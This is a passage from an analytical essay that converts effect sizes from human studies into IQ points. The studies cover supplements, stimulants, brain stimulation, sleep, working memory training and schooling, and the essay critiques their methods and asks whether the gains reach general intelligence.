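In *Cognitive effects of two nutraceuticals Ginseng and Bacopa benchmarked against modafinil* (2013), the highest SMDs were 0.77 for modafinil (accuracy of visual and spatial memory), 0.86 for ginseng (simple reaction time) and 0.95 for bacopa (delayed word recall). Multiplying these by 15 gives 12, 13 and 14 IQ points. The modafinil figure is more than six times the pooled estimate from Roberts and colleagues.

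The review calculated effect sizes only for measures with statistically significant results, which inflates them just as publishing only significant trials does. With 20 people on the drug and 20 on a placebo, a result is significant only if the SMD is at least 0.64, so every benefit counted from such a trial would look like at least 9.6 IQ points. Picking the highest of these figures inflates the estimate further.

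These figures also come from single tests. If bacopa did raise delayed word recall by 0.95 SD and changed nothing else, full-scale IQ would rise by just under 2 points, even if the IQ test included a word-recall subtest.

### Caffeine and nicotine

Caffeine's effects seem to be narrow. Repantis, Bovy and colleagues (2021) compared it with methylphenidate and modafinil in a single trial, *Cognitive enhancement effects of stimulants*. Caffeine improved sustained attention, methylphenidate improved memory 24 hours after learning, and modafinil had no significant effect on any test. *Effects of Acute Caffeine Supplementation*, a meta-analysis of 26 crossover trials with female team-sport athletes, found a small, consistent benefit for physical performance, but the cognitive results were borderline or not significant and came from only a few studies.

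A gain of 0.4 on attention alone would be worth 0.8 IQ points. But volunteers in caffeine trials often go without coffee beforehand, so part of any gain may come from ending withdrawal. Researchers who would benefit from caffeine also probably drink it already, so their current output would include the benefit.

The evidence for nicotine is somewhat stronger. *Meta-analysis of the acute effects of nicotine and smoking on human performance* (2010) covered 41 placebo-controlled studies of non-smokers and of smokers who had abstained for no more than two hours, so relief from withdrawal can't explain much of the benefit. Nicotine improved six of the nine abilities tested, with SMDs from 0.16 to 0.44. One was fine motor control, which has little to do with reasoning, and the others involved attention and memory. A gain of that size on one subtest would add 0.3 to 0.9 points to full-scale IQ.

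*Nicotine and its derivatives in disorders of cognition* describes a later meta-analysis by Majdi and colleagues of nicotine patches in healthy non-smokers. The meta-analysis found a benefit for attention but none for memory. Its overall SMD of 0.23 would convert to 4.7 IQ points if every subtest gained equally, but that assumption is hard to defend because memory didn't improve.

### Creatine

The body uses creatine to replenish energy in its cells. People make some of it themselves and get the rest from meat, fish or supplements. In *The effects of creatine supplementation on cognitive performance*, Sandkühler and colleagues (2023) gave 123 people 5 grams a day for six weeks and a placebo for another six. They registered the trial in advance. Its two tests were Raven's matrices, which are abstract pattern puzzles, and backward digit span, in which people repeat a string of digits in reverse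 order.

The SMD was 0.09 on Raven's matrices and 0.17 on digit span. The paper converts these to 1 and 2.5 IQ points, treating each test as if it were an IQ test. Neither gain was statistically significant, although digit span came close (p = 0.06). The 1-point figure is more relevant to general intelligence, because the matrices have a high g-loading. A gain of 0.17 on digit span alone would add only 0.3 points to full IQ. If creatine raised g, the matrices should have improved more than digit span. They improved less, but both estimates are too imprecise for the order to mean much.

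Rae and colleagues (2003) found far larger effects in an earlier trial, *Oral creatine monohydrate supplementation improves brain performance*. They gave 45 young vegetarians the same daily dose for the same six weeks, and reported improvements on both kinds of test with p-values below 0.0001. About half of the people in the 2023 trial were vegetarians too, and they didn't appear to benefit more than the others, even though vegetarians get very little creatine from food and so might have had more to gain. The estimate from the larger 2023 trial is safer to use.

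### Knapsacks, exams and chess

Laboratory tests are shorter and simpler than the problems researchers work on. In *Not so smart?*, Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023) gave 40 adults a harder task. Participants saw a set of items, each with a weight and a value, and had to fill a knapsack with the most valuable combination that stayed under a weight limit. The number of possible combinations grows so fast with the number of items that trying them all is impractical, so people need a systematic approach. Each participant took methylphenidate, d-amphetamine, modafinil and a placebo in four separate sessions at least a week apart, and attempted each of eight problems twice per session.

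The drugs made people work harder. On methylphenidate they spent about 29 seconds longer on each attempt and moved about six more items in or out of the knapsack. They spent nearly as long on the easiest problems as they did on the hardest with placebo. But they were no more likely to find the best solution, and the value of their knapsacks fell slightly. People found the best solution about half the time. Each move added less value than on placebo, and people's first full knapsack had fewer items in common with the best one. Bowman and colleagues conclude that the drugs made people more persistent and less systematic.

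The trial's registration, *Pharmaceutical enhancement of complex problem-solving in healthy adults* (2017), lists accuracy as the primary outcome and the value of the solution as a secondary one. The drop in value is therefore weaker evidence than the lack of improvement in accuracy. Participants also took several standard laboratory tests, and a drug's effect on someone's test scores didn't predict its effect on their knapsack solutions. This is a problem for any conversion that starts from laboratory tests, because such conversions assume that people who gain on the tests also gain on complex problems.

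An exam is closer to ordinary intellectual work. Sambeth, Toth and Blokland (2025), in *Methylphenidate (Ritalin) does not improve exam performance in an experimental setting*, had 75 students study four short texts and take an exam on them the next day. One group took methylphenidate before studying, another took it before the exam, and a third took only placebos. The average scores were 39.4, 40.9 and 37.8 out of 72, and the differences weren't statistically significant.

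The paper's title makes a stronger claim than its data support. The reported averages and standard errors give an SMD of about 0.16 for taking the drug before studying and 0.36 for taking it before the exam. With about 25 students per group, each estimate is uncertain by more than half an SD in either direction, so the trial could easily have missed a gain of 0.2 SD. On multiple-choice questions about facts, both drug groups scored about 0.48 SD above the placebo group, close to the 0.43 for recall in the pooled trials. Neither drug group scored higher than the placebo group on multiple-choice questions that required inference. None of these differences was significant either, but they are consistent with the drug helping memory more than reasoning.

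Chess has its own rating scale, which allows a different conversion. In *Methylphenidate, modafinil, and caffeine for cognitive enhancement in chess* (2017), Andreas Franke, Klaus Lieb and colleagues recruited 39 male players with an average IQ of 127 and an average rating of about 1700, according to Quartz. On four separate days, each player took methylphenidate, modafinil, caffeine or a placebo, and played 20 games against a computer program set to his strength, with 15 minutes per game for all his moves.

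Across all 3,059 games, none of the substances significantly improved results. Players thought longer on all three and lost more games by running out of time. When the researchers removed the 183 games lost on time, players did significantly better on methylphenidate and modafinil than on placebo. ECNP's *Cognitive enhancing drugs can improve chess play* (2017), a press release from the society that publishes the journal, compares the gain to having the white pieces in every game, which raises the chance of winning by about 5%.

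Chess players use the Elo system, in which the expected score (the average result, counting a win as 1 and a draw as half) depends on the difference between two ratings:

Expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−difference/400))

Two equally rated players each have an expected score of 0.50. For one of them to have an expected score of 0.55, his rating must be 35 points higher, which matches the figure in Quartz. Assuming that tournament players' ratings have an SD of about 300 points, the gain is 0.12 SD. This can't be multiplied by 15 to give IQ points, because chess skill also depends on many years of practice, but it is similar to the small effects in laboratory tests.

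Even 35 points is probably too many. The drugs caused many of the losses on time, so excluding those games leaves out a drawback of the drugs but keeps the benefit. A reader commenting under *Proven* (McClain, 2017), a report on the trial for chess players, added that players tend to run short of time in difficult positions, which they might have lost anyway. Lieb told McClain that the games had been too short and that other researchers would need to replicate the result. *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement* (Mihailov and Savulescu, 2018) puts the gain in average score at 3 to 4 percentage points, which is 21 to 28 rating points for evenly matched players.

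Franke and colleagues concluded that the drugs made players more able or willing to spend time on a decision, rather than improving their thinking per minute. That might help scientists more than it helped the chess players, who lost if they ran out of their 15 minutes. But in the knapsack trial, where the four-minute limit affected only about 1% of attempts, participants' extra effort didn't produce better solutions.

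### People who already perform well

An average gain may overstate what a drug does for an able researcher. Mihailov and Savulescu cite several studies in which methylphenidate improved working memory in people with low initial scores and impaired it in people with high ones, and others in which modafinil helped people with high IQs less. In the knapsack trial, people whose moves were more productive than average on placebo tended to fall below average on each of the drugs. But Sambeth and colleagues found that students' digit spans made no difference to the exam results. Chance can also make low scorers seem to benefit more, because someone who has a bad day on placebo will usually appear to improve on the drug. Few trials have tested people as able as leading scientists, so it's safest to assume that such people gain no more than average and may gain nothing.

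## Brain stimulation and sleep in IQ points

Researchers can aim a stimulation device roughly at one brain region, whereas a pill reaches the whole brain. Trials on working memory (holding information in mind and using it) mostly target the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead.

*Working Memory and Transcranial-Alternating Current Stimulation* describes four main methods. Direct-current stimulation sends a weak, steady current through electrodes on the scalp. This slightly changes the voltage across neurons' membranes, so they fire more or less readily, but it doesn't make them fire by itself. Alternating-current stimulation uses a current that reverses direction in a smooth wave, which researchers can tune to one of the brain's own rhythms. Random-noise stimulation varies the current's strength and frequency at random. Magnetic stimulation uses an electromagnetic field to produce brief,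 much stronger currents in a small area of the brain.

### Direct and alternating current

*Transcranial direct current stimulation combined with cognitive training for working memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the newest pooled estimate for direct current, from 23 randomized trials in which healthy adults did 1 to 20 sessions of mental training. Participants got either real or sham stimulation with the same training, so the SMD measures what the current added. It was 0.19 averaged over all working memory tests, 0.42 on tasks people had practised, and 0.13 on tasks they hadn't, though the last wasn't statistically significant. At follow-up, the overall benefit was about as large as straight after training but only borderline significant. Checks found no clear publication bias, but Wang and colleagues rated only one of 40 sets of results as having a low risk of bias.

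A single session without a training programme looks less promising. *Boosting working memory*, a review of 43 studies, found that only 4 of 23 single-session experiments with direct current stimulation reported an effect. But a trial with 20 people per group has only about a one in ten chance of detecting a true SMD of 0.2, so the count is about as consistent with a small effect as with no effect and some selective reporting.

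Better stimulation settings might help, but nobody seems to know what they are. *Towards optimized methodological parameters for maximizing the behavioral effects* (Santander, Leslie and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 721 effects from 106 reports on healthy young adults. It compared ten features of the experiments, including brain region, current strength and number of sessions, and few made a consistent difference. Increasing the current may not work either. The paper cites experiments in which 1 milliampere made motor neurons less excitable and 2 milliamperes made them more excitable.

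The published results for alternating current are more positive. Grover, Fayzullina and colleagues (2023), in *A meta-analysis suggests that tACS improves cognition*, pooled 102 studies of 2,893 people, including older adults and people with psychiatric illnesses. They found modest to moderate improvements in several abilities, including fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. When researchers stimulated two brain regions at once, performance rose or fell depending on whether the two currents were in step. Grover told *Scientific American* that many findings in the literature conflicted, but that the technique seemed to change mental function in the short term. Lee, Lee and Kang (2023), in *A meta-analysis showing improved cognitive performance in healthy young adults*, found small benefits across 56 studies, 48 of which used only one session.

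Hou, Mao and Zhang (2025), in *Effect of theta-transcranial alternating current stimulation on working memory performance*, looked only at stimulation near the theta rhythm, a brain wave of 4 to 8 cycles per second that gets stronger when people use working memory. The SMD across 21 studies was 0.41, about twice the figure for direct current. But when they corrected for missing unfavourable studies, the SMD fell to 0.08 and was no longer significant. They still conclude that theta stimulation improves working memory, which only the uncorrected figure supports. Small studies can get larger effects for reasons other than selective publication, so the correction is rough and the true effect may lie between the two figures.

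The table converts these results to IQ points in two ways. One multiplies them by 15, and the other assumes, as before, that only one of the ten subtests in an IQ test improves.

| Stimulation and outcome | SMD (95% interval) | SMD × 15 | Full IQ points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct current with training, all working memory tests | 0.19 (0.06 to 0.32) | 2.9 | 0.4 (0.1 to 0.6) |
| Direct current with training, practised tasks | 0.42 (0.18 to 0.67) | 6.4 | 0.9 (0.4 to 1.3) |
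| Direct current with training, unpractised tasks | 0.13 (−0.04 to 0.30) | 2.0 | 0.3 (−0.1 to 0.6) |
| Theta alternating current, as published | 0.41 (0.21 to 0.60) | 6.1 | 0.8 (0.4 to 1.2) |
| Theta alternating current, corrected for missing studies | 0.08 (−0.05 to 0.22) | 1.2 | 0.2 (−0.1 to 0.4) |

Some IQ tests have two working memory subtests, which would double the values in the last column. Even then, no row would reach 2 points except at the upper end of its interval.

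### Gains on practised tasks

The largest figure for direct current stimulation, 0.42, is the least informative about g, because practice can raise a score on one task without improving performance on others. The sham group practised too, so the ordinary effect of practice cancels out. But if the current helps people learn the task faster, the extra learning may be as specific to that task as ordinary practice is.

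If the current worked only through g, unpractised tests with similar g-loadings should have improved about as much as the practised ones. They improved less than a third as much, but the estimates are imprecise and chance could explain the difference (p = 0.08). A test could also count as unpractised even if it closely resembled the practised one. In the n-back task, for example, people watch or hear a sequence and say whether each item matches the one a set number of steps earlier. An n-back with locations counted as unpractised for someone who had trained on one with words.

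Random-noise stimulation had a more striking effect in a trial by Zacharopoulos, Dehghani and colleagues (2025), *Functional connectivity and GABAergic signaling modulate the enhancement effect of neurostimulation*. For five days, 72 young adults learned to solve new arithmetic problems, some by applying a rule and others by memorizing the answers. A third received stimulation over the prefrontal cortex, a third over the parietal cortex (towards the back of the head), and a third received sham stimulation. The prefrontal group solved the rule-based problems about half a second faster than the sham group, whose baseline in the statistical model was 3.2 seconds. Parietal stimulation had no significant effect.

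If we treat the prefrontal result as a simple comparison between two groups of 24, the SMD is about 0.8, or 12 IQ points (0.8 × 15). But this result measures how fast people applied a rule they were practising. Zacharopoulos and colleagues gave everyone a standard mathematics test, scored on the same scale as IQ, but used it to match the groups before training, not as an outcome. A gain on that test would have been much better evidence of a general improvement. The benefit came mainly in people with weaker connections between the prefrontal and parietal regions, who tend to learn this kind of calculation less well, so researchers who are already good at mathematics may have less to gain.

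Matrix puzzles are more relevant because they have a high g-loading. In *The influence of transcranial alternating current stimulation (tACS) on fluid intelligence*, Neubauer, Wammerl and colleagues (2017) gave 20 people theta stimulation and then tested them on matrices and paper-folding problems. Performance improved on the difficult matrix items. However, a crossover trial with 20 people can only reach significance if d_z is at least 0.47, so any significant effect will look fairly large. Showing whether g had changed would take a much bigger trial with several reasoning tests.

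### A night without sleep

Sleep research reports larger effects than stimulation research, but most of these effects are losses from going without sleep. *A Meta-Analysis of the Impact of Short-Term Sleep Deprivation on Cognitive Variables* (Lim and Dinges, 2010) pooled 70 articles on healthy adults who stayed awake for roughly one or two days. The biggest effect was on simple attention, often tested by having people press a button whenever a signal appears. The SMD for lapses, meaning missed or very late responses, was −0.76. It was −0.56 for accuracy on working memory tests, −0.30 for the speed of simple mental operations, and only −0.13 for reasoning and verbal knowledge (95% confidence interval −0.27 to 0.02).

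These figures should be close to ordinary SMDs. Lim and Dinges preferred to divide by the SD of people's changes in score, but they often had to assume that scores before and after sleep loss correlated at 0.5, which makes the two kinds of effect size equal. Correlations in their own laboratory were mostly between 0.4 and 0.6, and using those values instead would change the results by about 10% at most. The formula they used when a paper reported only a t-value could cause a larger error. It is meant for comparing separate groups, and if they also used it when the same people took both tests, those effects came out about twice as large as they should have.

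Multiplying −0.76 by 15 would suggest that a sleepless night costs 11 IQ points, but ordinary IQ tests don't measure lapses of this kind. It makes more sense to match each effect to the subtests it resembles. The fourth edition of the Wechsler test for adults based full-scale IQ on ten subtests: six of reasoning and verbal knowledge, two of working memory and two of processing speed. Assuming again that the subtests correlate at 0.5 on average, a night without sleep would have these effects:

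| Ability | SMD | Subtests affected | Change in full IQ points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and verbal knowledge | −0.13 | six | −1.5 |
| Working memory | −0.56 | two | −2.2 |
| Processing speed | −0.30 | two | −1.2 |
| All three | | ten | about −5 |

Uncertainty about reasoning alone means the total loss could be anywhere from 3 to 7 points. This is a loss in performance on the day, and people should regain the points when they recover.

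### Why lost attention isn't lost IQ

Sleepy people doing dull vigilance tests drift off for a second or two at a time, but a harder task can hold their attention. Lim and Dinges describe a similar theory, in which performance drops most on monotonous tasks because people have to make themselves concentrate. One study in their analysis tested 76 people on both kinds of task after 30 hours awake. Scores on a vigilance test were 0.8 to 0.9 SD worse, while the effect on logical reasoning was recorded as zero.

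The evidence on reasoning is limited, though. Two of the trials used Raven's matrices. Sleep loss lowered scores by 0.92 SD in one, with 16 people, but scores rose by 0.20 SD in the other, with 24. Several other reasoning results appear in the analysis as exactly zero, probably because the original papers reported only that a difference wasn't significant. That would pull the average towards zero, so the true loss may be larger than 0.13 SD. But it would have to be about six times as large to match the loss in attention.

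*Effects of Partial and Acute Total Sleep Deprivation on Performance* found the same pattern in an experiment that tested many abilities. Repeated short nights and a complete loss of sleep both harmed sustained attention more than working memory. Sleep loss did no more damage when the working memory task was harder, which suggests that it doesn't mainly reduce the capacity for complex thought. Results for other abilities are less consistent. *The effects of sleep deprivation on cognitive flexibility* reviewed 17 studies of how well people adapt to changing rules and tasks. Eight found that sleep loss made people worse at this, six found no decline and two found some improvement.

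Vigilance results are also unusually sensitive to the choice of SD. In *Acute sleep deprivation disrupts emotion, cognition, inflammation, and cortisol*, young adults responded 30 milliseconds more slowly after a sleepless night. The reported effect size of 0.45 (7 IQ points) is a d_z, which divides the average change by the SD of the individual changes. Dividing by the SD of rested scores instead gives 1.08 (16 points). The two differ this much because reaction times varied much more after the sleepless night. Accuracy on the n-back task didn't fall, but practice may have hidden some of the impairment, since people were faster on several other tests after the sleepless night than before it.

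Full-scale IQ can also miss losses that matter to a researcher. According to *Sleep Deprivation and Memory*, a pair of meta-analyses, losing sleep before learning something reduces later memory for it by 0.62 SD, and losing sleep after learning it reduces memory by 0.28 SD. A scientist who reads papers the morning after a sleepless night will probably remember less of them, even if an IQ test that day showed only a modest drop.

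### Removing a deficit and raising a ceiling

An SMD of 0.5 could mean that tired people returned to normal or that rested people rose above it. Only the second raises a person's maximum performance, and the trial's control group determines which one the SMD measures.

*Acute caffeine supplementation as a nutrition-based strategy* pooled trials on sleep-deprived military personnel. Compared with a placebo, caffeine improved complex tasks, such as logical reasoning and learning, by 0.54 SD. If every subtest of an IQ test improved that much, full IQ would rise by 11 points. But the placebo groups were sleep-deprived too, so the difference is probably in large part a loss that caffeine prevented. Rested people seem to gain less from caffeine, as they do from modafinil.

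Better sleep can raise a person's performance only to its rested level. One short night may lower performance only slightly. *Impact of one night of sleep restriction on sleepiness and cognitive function* (2024), a meta-analysis of 44 studies, found that people given only two to six hours to sleep were clearly sleepier, but it describes earlier findings on a single short night as equivocal. In *Executive functioning is preserved in healthy young adults under acute sleep restriction*, losing three hours of sleep in one night had no measurable effect on selective attention, self-control or decision-making. *Sleep, Physical Activity, and Executive Functions in Students* describes a similar result for working memory after two lost hours. It also notes that in research on students, the comparison group may be short of sleep too, which would hide a real effect.

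Repeated short nights could be worse. *Effects of sleep deprivation on performance* (1996), a meta-analysis of 19 studies, found that partial sleep loss did more harm than total sleep loss. That would be surprising for one short night, but it's plausible for many in a row.

Naps can also help people who slept normally the night before, but estimates of the benefit vary widely. *Effects of a Short Daytime Nap on the Cognitive Performance* pooled 11 studies with 381 people and found an overall SMD of 0.18, with a larger effect on alertness (0.29). If every subtest gained 0.18, full IQ would rise by 3.6 points. But the benefit lasted mainly for the first two hours after the nap, so it would average 0.9 points over an eight-hour working day, and the naps took 55 minutes on average. *Multiple Health Outcomes of Daytime Napping* cites another meta-analysis, of 18 trials, with an SMD of 0.69 for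 naps after a normal night, which would add 14 IQ points if every subtest gained that much. An effect that large is hard to believe, because it would mean that a nap helps a rested person more than a sleepless night harms working memory.

Trials of longer nights also had mixed results. In *Chronotype predicts working memory-dependent regional cerebral oxygenation*, people who usually slept 6 hours 47 minutes slept more than 9 hours. Their throughput on the cognitive task, a score that combines speed and accuracy, didn't change (0.00), and their reaction times were slightly slower. But in *Single-Night Sleep Extension Enhances Morning Physical and Cognitive Performance*, 24 active students who already slept nearly 8 hours slept another 55 minutes. Their simple reaction times improved by 0.66 SD, and their scores for crossing out target digits improved by 0.40 SD.

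Those students knew which night they had slept longer and may have tried harder after it. Neither of their tests required much reasoning. If the digit task were one of the ten subtests in an IQ test, a gain of 0.40 would add 0.8 IQ points.

How much a researcher could gain from more sleep therefore depends on how they sleep now. One who works through the night once every two weeks loses about 5 points on one working day in ten, an average of 0.5 points per working day, plus anything lost while recovering. Someone who has slept four hours a night for months might be several points sharper each day if they slept properly. A researcher who is already rested would gain close to nothing from sleeping more, and would have less time to work.

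## Cognitive training and schooling in IQ points

The effects of training can last for years, whereas a stimulant wears off within hours and one night's sleep has little effect on work a week later. People who practise a mental task nearly always get better at it, but a conversion to IQ points depends on whether the improvement spreads to tasks they haven't practised, which psychologists call transfer. Transfer is near when the tasks are similar, such as two memory exercises, and far when they are different, such as a memory exercise and reasoning puzzles. A rise in g would have to produce far transfer.

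### Working memory training

*Improving fluid intelligence with training on working memory* (Jaeggi et al., 2008) raised hopes for far transfer by reporting that a memory exercise had improved people's scores on reasoning tests. Participants practiced the dual n-back, a version of the n-back task in which people follow two sequences at once and the difficulty increases as they improve. They trained for about 25 minutes a day for 8, 12, 17 or 19 days, and solved matrix puzzles before and after. The trained groups improved more on the puzzles than the untrained ones, and gains were larger with longer training.

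According to *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity*, training accounted for 7% of the variation in matrix puzzle scores. In a simple comparison of two equal groups, that would be an SMD of about 0.55, or 8 IQ points. The true figure may be lower, because this kind of analysis often leaves out stable differences between people.

The untrained groups were passive controls, which did nothing between the two tests. Someone who has trained every day for weeks probably expects to do better on the second test and may try harder. An active control group does a different but equally demanding programme, so its members should have similar expectations.

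Au and colleagues (2015) pooled 20 n-back studies with 1,022 participants and found an SMD of 0.24 on tests of fluid intelligence (recounted in Lawlor-Savage and Goghari, 2016, *Dual N-Back Working Memory Training in Healthy Adults*). Multiplying by 15 gives 3.6 IQ points. If the gain were confined to one of the ten subtests in an IQ test, it would add only 0.5 points to the full score. Critics disputed how the pooled studies handled control groups, and *Reliable gains?* (2015) argued that the studies were far too small. They averaged about 25 people per group, and a simple comparison of two groups that size has only about a 13% chance of detecting a true SMD of 0.24. Comparing each person with their own earlier score raises that chance only a little.

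A larger meta-analysis by Melby-Lervåg and colleagues (2016) covered 87 studies of working memory training. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* reports its results as SMDs of about 0.8 on the trained tasks, 0.3 on other memory tasks and less than 0.1 on tests resembling intelligence tests. Multiplied by 15, these become 12, 4.5 and less than 1.5 points. Sala, Gobet and colleagues then pooled meta-analyses covering children, healthy adults and older people. *There is No Supporting Evidence for a Far Transfer*, a 2024 review of training for athletes, draws on their work to conclude that near transfer occurs but far transfer does not. Against active controls, the effect on distant tasks falls to about zero.

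The newest estimate for reasoning is the lowest. *Can we enhance working memory?* (2024) combined 33 comparisons with 2,729 participants and found an SMD of 0.007 for fluid intelligence, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.105 to 0.118. That is about 0.1 IQ points, and the upper end of the interval is about 1.8. The meta-analysis found no sign that trials with larger gains in working memory also had larger gains in reasoning, though its estimate of this relationship was imprecise. We would expect such a pattern if better working memory caused better reasoning.

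Some trials have included both an active control group and an untrained group, because an active control programme might itself raise intelligence and so hide a real benefit of training. In *Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence*, young adults did 20 sessions of either the dual n-back or an exercise in tracking moving objects, and a third group did no training. Both trained groups got much better at their own exercise and were still better six months later, but neither improved more than the untrained group on any other test.

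*Working memory training in healthy young adults* (2017) compared six weeks of online memory training with speed training and with no contact, and again found no difference in transfer. Lawlor-Savage and Goghari also found no benefit in a five-week trial with 57 people aged 30 to 60. A trial of that size couldn't rule out a gain of 0.24 by itself, but the pooled results make such a gain unlikely.

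### What a second attempt changes

In the 2017 trial, scores on several intelligence tests rose in all three groups, including the people who did nothing for six weeks, because everyone was taking the tests for the second time.

The publisher of the Wechsler test for children measured this practice effect when it released the fourth edition. *WISC–IV Technical Report #2* (Williams, Weiss and Rolfhus, 2003) gives results for 243 children who took the test twice, about a month apart. Their average full-scale IQ rose from 101.0 to 106.6 without any training in between. This gain of 5.6 points is larger than almost any so far from a drug or a brain stimulator. The technical report gives it as an SMD of 0.46, which would convert to 6.9 points using an SD of 15. That is too high because these children's scores had an SD of only about 12.

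Te Nijenhuis, van Vianen and van der Flier (2007), in *Score gains on g-loaded tests*, cite a meta-analysis in which practice raised intelligence test scores by 0.25 SD and practice with coaching by 0.51 SD, or about 4 and 8 IQ points. They suggest that an hour of simple training might be enough to raise scores on Raven's matrices by a full SD, or 15 IQ points. That would move an average scorer above five-sixths of the population, and an hour of training is unlikely to raise intelligence that much.

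### Checking whether the gain is in g

If practice works only through g, gains on the Wechsler retest should be proportional to the subtests' g-loadings. The table compares the two for four subtests, each with an SD of 3 in the general population. The g-loadings come from *Exploratory Factor Analyses of the French WISC-V (WISC-VFR) for Five Age Groups*, which analyzed a later edition in another country, so they match the retest data only approximately. The last column divides each gain by the loading and multiplies by 15 to show how far g would have to rise to explain the gain.

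| Subtest | g-loading | Average score, first and second time | Gain in SDs | Rise in g needed, in IQ points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.70 | 10.1, 10.4 | 0.10 | 2 |
| Block Design (copying patterns with blocks) | 0.65 | 10.0, 11.2 | 0.40 | 9 |
| Coding (matching symbols to a key at speed) | 0.44 | 10.4, 11.8 | 0.47 | 16 |
| Cancellation (crossing out target pictures) | 0.28 | 10.2, 11.3 | 0.37 | 20 |

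The four values in the last column should be roughly equal, but they range from 2 to 20. Coding improved nearly five times as much as Vocabulary, even though Coding has a much lower loading. Across the 12 subtests in both editions, the correlation between loading and gain is about −0.7.

The smallest gain also limits how much g can have risen. Comprehension, which has a g loading of 0.59, improved by only 0.07 SD. If practice doesn't make people worse at any specific skill, g can have risen by at most 0.07/0.59, or about 0.11 SD (1.7 IQ points). Sampling error could move this limit by about 2 points. At least part of the 5.6-point rise in full IQ must therefore have come from familiarity with particular tasks.

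Te Nijenhuis and colleagues did a similar calculation for 64 retest studies with 26,990 participants. After corrections for measurement error and other distortions, the correlation between g-loadings and gains was −1.06. A true correlation can't be below −1, so they read the result as −1.00 and concluded that the gains contained no g.

That conclusion is a little too strong. The correlation describes the pattern of the gains, not their size. Suppose practice raised g by 0.1 SD and also raised specific skills, by 0.5 SD on the least g-loaded tests, falling to zero on the most g-loaded. The correlation would still be close to −1, even though g had risen by 1.5 IQ points. But they also cite evidence that practice makes a test a poorer measure of g. In one experiment, nine hours of practice lowered a test's g-loading from 0.46 to 0.39.

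Preschool programmes for disadvantaged children show a similar pattern. In *What does it take to show IQ gains?* (2014), Gwern Branwen quotes a meta-analysis of eight sets of results from Head Start and similar programmes, in which gains correlated with g-loadings at −0.51, or −0.80 after corrections. The analysis suggests that teachers had covered material like that in the tests. This would help explain why the gains fade, since tests for older children contain different items.

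Branwen thinks such "hollow" gains would also explain the early n-back results, but notes that most of those trials can't be checked because they used only one reasoning test. A commenter asked why someone who had trained every component of an IQ test wouldn't simply be more intelligent. Another replied that nobody can train for every intellectual task. This reply is decisive for researchers, because research consists largely of problems that nobody has practised.

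### How researchers measure the effect of schooling

School is a much longer course of training than any n-back trial. People with more education score higher on intelligence tests, partly because children who score higher stay in education longer. *How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) pooled studies, covering more than 600,000 people in total, that used three methods to separate the effect of education from this selection.

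Some studies test people in childhood and again as adults, then compare those with the same early score but different amounts of education. Others use changes in schooling laws. In the 1960s, Norway raised compulsory schooling by two years, but municipalities made the change at different times. Researchers could therefore compare the scores of young men entering military service who were similar except in where and when they had grown up. They estimated a gain of 3.7 IQ points per extra year of schooling.

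The remaining method uses the birthday cutoff for starting school. A child born just before the cutoff starts a year earlier than one born just after it, though the two are almost the same age. Researchers plot scores against age within each grade and extend the two trends to the cutoff. Any gap between them at that point is the effect of a year of school. A study of more than 12,000 Israeli children found such a gap on all twelve tests, and a year of school had about twice the effect of a year of age.

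| Comparison | Average age at the later test | IQ points per extra year (95% interval) | After correction for publication bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same early score, more education | 63 | 1.2 (0.8 to 1.6) | 1.1 |
| Before and after a change in the law | 48 | 2.1 (0.9 to 3.2) | 1.4 |
| Either side of a birthday cutoff | 10 | 5.2 (4.2 to 6.3) | 4.2 |

These figures are SMDs multiplied by 15, mostly from single tests rather than full IQ scores. The highest figure comes from children tested while still at school, often on things they had just been taught. The gain was 6.2 points per year on reading, arithmetic and other school subjects, and 3.8 on other tests. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no birthday-cutoff study that checked whether the gain lasted into adulthood.

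The estimates from changes in the law are the most useful for judging lasting effects. They showed no decline with age, even among people around 70. But they describe people who would otherwise have left school as early as they could, which excludes nearly everyone who becomes a scientist. *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease* found an effect of similar size using genetic variants linked to longer schooling as a kind of natural experiment. It estimated that each extra year raises intelligence by 0.16 SD, or 2.4 points. However, these variants may lengthen schooling by making people more intelligent, and the two effects are difficult to separate.

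### General intelligence or specific skills

Schooling clearly raises test scores, and the gains last much longer than those from a drug. Whether it raises g is less certain. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob couldn't determine this because nearly all the studies they pooled had examined tests one at a time.

An earlier paper, *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* (Ritchie, Bates and Deary, 2015), examined ten tests together, using data on 1,091 Scots. Most had taken an intelligence test at age 11, and all were tested at about 70. The paper compared three models, each of which adjusted for the score at 11. In the first, education raised g, which raised all ten scores. In the second, education raised g and also directly raised scores on a few tests. In the third, education directly raised scores on individual tests but did not affect g.

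The third model fitted best. In it, education improved scores on seven of the ten tests, with the largest effect on remembering a story. It had no detectable direct effect on the other three, which all involved holding a sequence in mind. In one of the paper's checks, the third model was only slightly better than the second. But any leftover bias probably favours finding an effect on g, because a single test at age 11 can't fully capture how bright a child is. If brighter children stayed at school longer than their scores would predict, their advantage at 70 would look like an effect of education on g.

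Other evidence suggests that schooling does more than teach facts. Judd, Sauce and Klingberg (2022), in *Schooling substantially improves intelligence*, applied the birthday-cutoff method to 6,567 children aged 9 to 11 and found that schooling improved working memory, knowledge and fluid reasoning by similar amounts. In the studies of changes in the law, scores on tests of reasoning, memory and speed rose 2.3 points per year, while those on vocabulary and knowledge rose 1.0, though the difference could be due to chance. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* (2020) suggests that school might improve reasoning scores by teaching better strategies and test-taking skills, or by exercising memory and reasoning while the brain is developing. Better strategies could raise scores on many tests without raising g.

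The Scottish study is the most direct test, so the most likely explanation is that school builds a broad set of skills but changes g little. Those skills may still be very useful, but treating IQ points gained from schooling as equivalent to an IQ difference between two people with equal schooling would probably overstate the gain in g.

### A researcher with 20 years of education

Twenty years of schooling at 5.2 points per year would add 104 IQ points, so the effect on young schoolchildren can't continue at the same rate. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob expected the effect to level off but knew of no rigorous study that had tested this.

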